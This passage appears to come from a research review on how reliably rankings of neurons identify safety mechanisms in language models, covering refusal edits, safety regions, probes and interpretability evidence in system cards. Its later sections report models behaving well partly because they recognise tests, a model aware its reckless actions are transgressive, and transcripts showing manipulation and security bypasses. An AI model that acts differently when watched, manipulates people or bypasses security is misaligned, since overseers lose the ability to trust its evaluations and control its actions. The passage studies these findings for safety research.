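LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 48.8% of the hate prompts before any edit, 82.4% after the edit based on LRP, and 84.4% after the one based on IG. On crime prompts, it refused 90.8% after the LRP edit and 83.8% after the IG edit. After either edit, it refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts in these two categories. Mean activation had been one of the most stable selectors, but an edit based on it lowered refusal of hate prompts to 12.4%.

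As a side effect, the IG and LRP edits raised refusals on a separate set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points, from 51%. For medical and legal prompts, the LRP edit required removing 10% of all rows, after which the model solved none of the maths problems.

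IG did better in nine of the ten comparisons on the two smaller LLaMA models, but the methods were roughly even on the two larger models.

IG and LRP ranked mostly different rows highest. For each model and category, the two methods' lists of the top 1% of rows had a Jaccard overlap of 3% to 6%, so 6% to 11% of each list also appeared in the other, compared with about 1% by chance. Eswar and colleagues measured overlap on these lists, not on the sets they removed, which contained between 0.5% and 15% of the rows. For hate prompts in LLaMA-3.1-8B, they removed 2% of rows using LRP and only 0.5% using IG.

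### Layer-matched controls

An attribution method might succeed because it picks the right layers, even if its choice of rows within them doesn't matter. To rule this out, Eswar and colleagues made three control edits for each LRP edit of LLaMA-3.1-8B. In each control, they removed as many rows from each layer as the LRP edit did, but chose the rows at random.

| Harmful prompts | Refused after the LRP edit | Refused after layer-matched random edits |
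|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows within each layer matters. The medical and legal results also show that damage alone does not produce refusals, since the random edits removed just as many rows. But this control covers only LRP on one model, so it does not show that IG's rows are equally specific.

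Eswar and colleagues claim that their sets are sufficient, because removing them installs refusal, and specific, because removing the layer-matched sets does not have the same effect. They do not claim that the sets are necessary or unique. IG and LRP select largely different rows, and removing either set can install refusal, so neither set is the only one that works. One working set may be enough for a researcher who wants to edit a model, but presenting the rows as *the* mechanism of refusal requires stronger evidence.

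They also conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", meaning that many different sets of rows will do. Several edits do work, but that doesn't show that the rows are redundant. If either of two sets of rows could keep the model compliant without the other, removing only one would leave it compliant. Here, removing either set makes the model refuse much more often. This fits better with compliance depending on both sets, or with many rows each contributing a little, so that removing enough of them makes the model refuse.

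The structure of MLP neurons in these models could also explain part of the low overlap. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of two rows, after passing one through an activation function that maps zero to zero, so setting either row to zero makes the neuron's output zero. If LRP picks one of the two rows and IG picks the other, zeroing their picks has the same effect even though they have no rows in common. About 78% of LRP's top rows for LLaMA-3.1-8B were of these two types, so measuring overlap by neuron instead of by row could give a higher figure.

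### Telling error from redundancy

Overlap alone cannot distinguish redundancy from error. Suppose six units tie and a method picks three of them at random each time. Two such picks have an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.37, whether any one of the six is enough to produce the behaviour or all six are idle and were listed only because of noise.

We can tell these cases apart by removing units. Let P be the units that appear only on the first of two lists, and Q the units that appear only on the second. The table shows how much the output drops when P, Q or both go from 1 to 0, in five simple networks where P and Q each act as a single unit.

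| Relationship | Output | Remove P | Remove Q | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | min(1, P + Q) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both needed | P × Q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate contributions | (P + Q)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Q is an error | P | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are errors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Redundancy is the only case where removing both does more damage than the two separate removals added together. The refusal experiment removed each set of rows separately but never removed both at once. If removing both shifted the model towards refusal no more than removing one, the two sets would probably be interrupting the same process. If the shifts added up, the sets would be making separate contributions.

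In a real network, the experiment could work like this:

1. Take lists of equal length from two methods, or from two data samples. Leave the units they share untouched, and call the rest P and Q.
2. On new prompts, remove P, then Q, then both. Measure the change in a continuous output, such as the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. Avoid percentages of the original behaviour, which, as Wu and colleagues show, can become enormous when that behaviour is close to zero.
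3. Repeat the removals with random sets that match P and Q in the number and type of units in each layer. Removing many units at once can do more damage than the separate removals suggest even without redundancy, so the excess for P and Q has to be larger than the excess for the random sets.
4. Repeat everything with several data samples and reference values, to check that the pattern does not depend on one choice.

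If removing Q does no more damage than removing a random set, with or without P in place, Q's high scores are probably errors. Showing that both lists are wrong is harder, because a third set of units might do the same job. A researcher who finds no effect from removing P and Q together should therefore score the remaining units again with both sets removed, as Gong and colleagues did with the name movers, and check whether any have become more important.

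## What safety claims can rest on a ranking of units

Researchers rank hidden units to decide which to edit, which to preserve during further training and which to monitor. A ranking can support one of these uses but not the others, because each use depends on a different claim.

### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | How redundancy can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: these units can change the behaviour | Intervene on the whole set and compare with matched random units | A unit with a working substitute seems to have no effect when removed |
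| Necessity: the behaviour fails without them | Remove the whole set at once | A backup takes over |
| Protection: preserving them preserves the behaviour | Freeze them, train the rest, then test the behaviour | The list omits a unit that is interchangeable with a listed one on the test prompts but not elsewhere |
| Completeness: nothing else is involved | Keep only the set, then remove only the set, then score the remaining units again | One member of a redundant pair reproduces the behaviour, so the other looks irrelevant |
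| Prediction: reading these units warns us | Test the predictions on new kinds of input | Units that were equally good predictors stop agreeing |

Shapley values and integrated gradients can help researchers choose the set of units, but neither method establishes any of these claims by itself. For example, researchers can't tell from a Shapley value whether a unit has a substitute.

A ranking best supports the claim that changing a set of units is sufficient to alter a behaviour. This claim is true if changing those units alters the behaviour more than changing matched random units does, even if many other sets could do the same. Eswar and colleagues' refusal edits support such a claim.

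Completeness is much harder to establish. In the four-unit network with all neurons at 1, A and C are not the whole mechanism, even though the output stays at 1.7 when B and D are set to zero. Removing A and C lowers the output only to 1.0, because B is still active.

Protection has a further problem because it concerns the network after further training. D currently does nothing, so it scores zero under every intervention on the original network. But training could give D an output weight of −1.7, which would cancel everything that A and C contribute.

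### Ten datasets, ten lists

Plans to protect a model's "safety region" during fine-tuning rest on the assumption that the region is a fixed part of the network. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying four published methods for identifying the region to ten datasets of harmful requests and checking whether each method found the same region every time.

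They could not reproduce the published results of SafeLayer, a method that looks for a block of consecutive layers. The other three methods score small parts of the network and keep the highest-scoring ones. One of these has two versions, SNIP and Wanda. The overlap in the table is the number of items on all ten lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Method | What it ranks | Overlap | Overlap without general-utility items |
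|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Individual weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Individual weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons (rows or columns of weights) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in small matrices added by fine-tuning | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

For the last column, Li and colleagues removed every item that the same method ranked highly on harmless requests. The large drop means the lists agreed mainly on items that also matter for harmless requests. The items specific to harmful requests varied much more between lists.

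The overlap also depends on the choice of datasets. Nine of the ten came from one source and covered very similar topics. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, the overlap seemed to stabilize as these nine were added to the original dataset, and the last one lowered it by only 3.3%. When the original dataset was added last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7%. Someone who had used only the nine similar datasets could have concluded that the method had found a stable region.

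Different harms may also involve different units. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that most of the top 20 safety neurons in Qwen3-4B also ranked highly for prompts about suicide. But the most important neuron for harmful requests in general was not among the top 500 for suicide.

Li and colleagues suggest compensation by other neurons as another possible explanation, though they did not remove or freeze any of the regions to test this. Their results are good evidence that these lists depend on the data, but do not establish whether the varying items are redundant, specific to certain topics, or just close to the cut-off.

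### Why NeST reports 90% overlap

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, report much higher agreement. They trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful from benign prompts by their MLP activations, and kept the neurons with unusually large positive weights. When they switched to a different set of harmful prompts, the old and new lists had a Jaccard overlap of 90.2% on average, and above 90% in six of the ten models.

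Much of the gap comes from the metric, because overlap across ten lists is a stricter measure than overlap between two. Suppose a share c of each list is the same in every list, and the rest appears in no other list. The overlap is then c/(2 − c) for two lists and c/(10 − 9c) for ten, so a pairwise overlap of 0.90 corresponds to 0.64 across ten lists, close to SafeNeuron's highest figure.

Qwen2.5-7B has the lowest overlap of any model in both studies, at 0.839 between two lists in NeST and 0.48 across ten lists with SafeNeuron. If the lists share a fixed core of neurons, 0.48 corresponds to a pairwise overlap of 0.82. If every neuron in a common pool has the same independent chance of appearing in each list, the same figure corresponds to 0.87. NeST's 0.839 falls between these two values, so the studies may not disagree on this model.

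The metric doesn't explain the lower overlap that remains after removing general-utility neurons. Comparing the lists after this removal may be fairer, because NeST's probe already contrasts harmful prompts with benign ones. For Qwen2.5-7B the ten-list figure is 0.14, which corresponds to a pairwise overlap of 0.45 to 0.70 under the same two assumptions, still well below 0.839.

Differences in method probably explain the rest. Behrouzi and colleagues used the same benign prompts for both lists, which left much of the probe's training data unchanged. They also found that changing only the probe's random seed reduced the overlap to 76.8% on average, and to 63.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. The seed therefore affected the lists more than the harmful prompts did. They attribute this to neurons that are redundant or close to the cut-off, but did not test either explanation.

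Even a perfectly stable list would not show that these neurons produce refusals, because the probe only learns to recognise harmful prompts.

### Training only the selected units

Behrouzi and colleagues also tested whether training only the selected neurons could make models safer. They gave neurons with similar activations a shared update. Across ten text models, the share of adversarial prompts that produced an unsafe answer fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, almost as low as after training the whole model (1.0%).

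This is strong evidence that changing these neurons is enough to change the behaviour, but weaker evidence that they are special, because the main comparisons are with other training methods, not with training the same number of random neurons. The cut-off is also not a natural boundary, since selecting more neurons reduced the unsafe share to 0.54% and selecting fewer raised it to 3.7%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, included a random control. They identified 800 components of Mistral-7B that mattered for a task, trained only those, and compared the result with that of training 800 randomly chosen components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. A component here is a whole weight matrix, which is much larger than a neuron.

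On an arithmetic task, training only the identified components or only the random ones gave better accuracy than training the whole model, but the identified components had no clear advantage over the random ones. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer components rather than from choosing the right ones.

Chen and colleagues explain this by showing that circuits change during fine-tuning. A list made beforehand can therefore omit components that will matter later, and those components then stay frozen during training. In a further test, they fine-tuned the whole model, used the resulting circuit to choose components, and then trained only those components from the original weights. This worked substantially better on arithmetic, which suggests that localisation can be useful but that the list made before training was out of date.

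Attention components moved more than MLP components, so Chen and colleagues expected localisation to work better for factual knowledge, which they associate with MLPs. They tested this by making the model forget either biology knowledge or the skill of continuing repeated sequences. Choosing components by localisation instead of at random improved forgetting by 2.0 percentage points for biology and 0.3 for the skill. This fits their explanation, but the differences are small and they tested only one task of each kind.

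Redundancy could contribute to the movement if training shifts a task to components that could already perform it, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. Li, Su and colleagues cite two papers in which freezing safety units preserved safety during fine-tuning and one in which it did not.

### Searching beyond the first list

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched for backups as part of their method. They studied refusals in ten models that accept both text and images:

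1. Shortlist neurons whose activations differ between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered.
2. Replace each neuron's activation with its mean on harmless requests, and measure how much less likely the model is to begin with a refusal.
3. Keep the neurons whose effects stand out from those of 300 control neurons in similar layers.
4. Hold all the confirmed neurons at their means and repeat the search, for three rounds in total.

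For text requests, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the neurons that the full search found. The third round still added 3 to 30 neurons per model, and in three models it added more than the second round did, so even the final lists are probably incomplete.

Some neurons found in a later round may be ones that earlier rounds never tested, rather than backups, because each round tested only a fixed number of top candidates. Conditional co-ablation could tell the two cases apart.

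A search can also miss a mechanism that exists. Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90% of the time when harmful images accompanied a neutral question, but no neuron passed the test for images. If many neurons contribute to the same behavior or can replace one another, the effect of each may be too small to detect.

Several studies have found that disabling small sets of safety neurons can weaken refusals. But it isn't always clear whether the neurons control the decision to refuse or only the wording of the refusal. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that in some models the standard refusal phrases changed far more than the number of refusals did. In *Perturbation Probing*, ablating the top 50 safety neurons of Qwen3-4B changed the form of the response without producing harmful content.

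Some training methods aim to make safety behaviour redundant. *NeuronGuard* (2026) trains a model to refuse while its known safety neurons are set to zero, so that other neurons learn to produce refusals. It then updates the list of safety neurons and repeats the process. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that its training made safety behaviour more redundant across neurons. If such training works, no short list of units will be necessary for refusal, and small ablation effects will be a sign of success.

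### Reading units as a warning

Redundancy is less of a problem for a monitor, which only needs to read a unit that carries the right information. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* tested probes that predict whether a model's answers are wrong. On biomedical questions from the BioASQ dataset, a probe that read eight of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 MLP neurons had an AUC of 0.974.

This figure probably overstates how well the probe would work in practice, because the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and discarded those that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The discarded questions are likely to be the hardest to classify.

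Performance also depended on the type of question. The BioASQ probe did best on its own dataset but transferred worst, with its AUC falling to 0.626 on general trivia questions from TriviaQA. A probe trained on TriviaQA reached 0.868 on BioASQ.

A third probe, trained on web questions from NQ-Open, shared no neurons with the BioASQ probe but had an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Different neurons can therefore carry much of the same information about whether an answer is wrong. The NQ-Open probe ranked the BioASQ answers fairly well, but its threshold for calling an answer wrong did not work there. Its balanced accuracy was only 54.0%, where guessing would give 50%, so it would have been almost useless as an alarm.

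### Conclusions in system cards

AI developers have started to use evidence about a model's internals in the safety assessment they publish with it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) examined, among other questions, whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

Anthropic identified directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent being tested or being in a fictional situation. Some were sparse autoencoder features, and others were differences between activations on contrasting prompts. Each direction spans many units, but claims about it need the same kinds of evidence as claims about individual units.

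The main experiment used 100 scenarios in which the model could misbehave. Normally it never did, and in more than 80% of them it mentioned that it might be in a test. Suppressing any of the directions made it say this less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features of the same strength caused no misbehaviour. In a second set of 50 scenarios, misbehaviour rose from zero to at most a few per cent, and in a third set it stayed at zero.

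Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on its awareness of being tested. The evidence supports a claim of sufficiency, that changing the directions linked to this awareness can change the behaviour in some scenarios. A stricter control would use features that are equally active in these scenarios but unrelated to testing. Anthropic also could not rule out that some directions combined awareness of tests with ethical behaviour.

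The same directions would be a poor way to detect misaligned responses. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the activations of four of the features only weakly predicted which ones would be misaligned.

Anthropic also saw reassuring signs that the model's good behaviour does not come only from recognising tests, since suppressing the directions often caused little or no misbehaviour. Redundancy weakens this argument, because if the model represents "this is a test" in several ways, suppressing one may leave the others working. The card reports the effect of each direction separately, so suppressing several at once would be a stricter check.

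Anthropic later tried attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it performs them. A relevant feature that is active during those actions would support a claim about what the model represents, but showing that the feature affects the actions would require intervening on it.

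*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search for training transcripts with unusually high feature activations, which found cases of manipulation and security bypasses. Redundancy doesn't undermine these findings, because people can check the flagged transcripts directly. But the search could miss misconduct that activates other features, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that no misconduct occurred.

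### A worked report on nine neurons

The claim in this example is that nine "hallucination neurons" in Gemma 3 4B affect how accurately the model answers TriviaQA questions. All the figures come from *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Question | Does removing the nine neurons change how often the model answers correctly? |
| Reference value | Zero |
| Overlap across methods | Only one of ten selected neurons was also in the top ten of a probe that spreads its weights over correlated neurons |
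| Overlap across samples | Average Jaccard overlap of 0.47 between five bootstrap samples |
| Joint ablation | Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% |
| Matched random control | Accuracy was 48.2% with random neurons from the same layers |
| Search for backups | None reported |

The two overlap figures come from a separate run that selected ten neurons, so they are better evidence about the selection method than about these nine neurons. In that run, seven of the ten neurons correlated above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had not selected.

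Removing the nine neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but removing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, so only about 1 point of the drop is specific to the selected neurons. The paper's significance test compares the ablated model with the intact one, not with the random control, and the paper gives no range for the random result. In the medical version of the model, removing random neurons changed accuracy more than removing the selected ones (1.8 points against 0.9), but in the opposite direction.

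The direction of the effect also doesn't fit the name "hallucination neurons". If the neurons caused wrong answers, removing them should have raised accuracy. One possible explanation is that the model declined to answer more often and the scoring counted refusals as wrong. Another is that the probe also selected neurons that predict correct answers.

The evidence supports the claim that setting these nine neurons to zero slightly lowers accuracy on TriviaQA, by about 1 point more than setting random neurons in the same layers to zero. It does not support the claim that the neurons are necessary for hallucination, or that they are the only ones involved.

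A researcher could search for backups by holding the nine neurons at zero and scoring the remaining neurons again, starting with those that correlate most strongly with the nine. The researcher could then test whether the best candidates are backups by removing them and the nine separately and together, as when distinguishing redundancy from error. If the candidates are not backups, redundancy is a less likely explanation for the small effect of removing the nine, though a larger group of backups could still be compensating for them.
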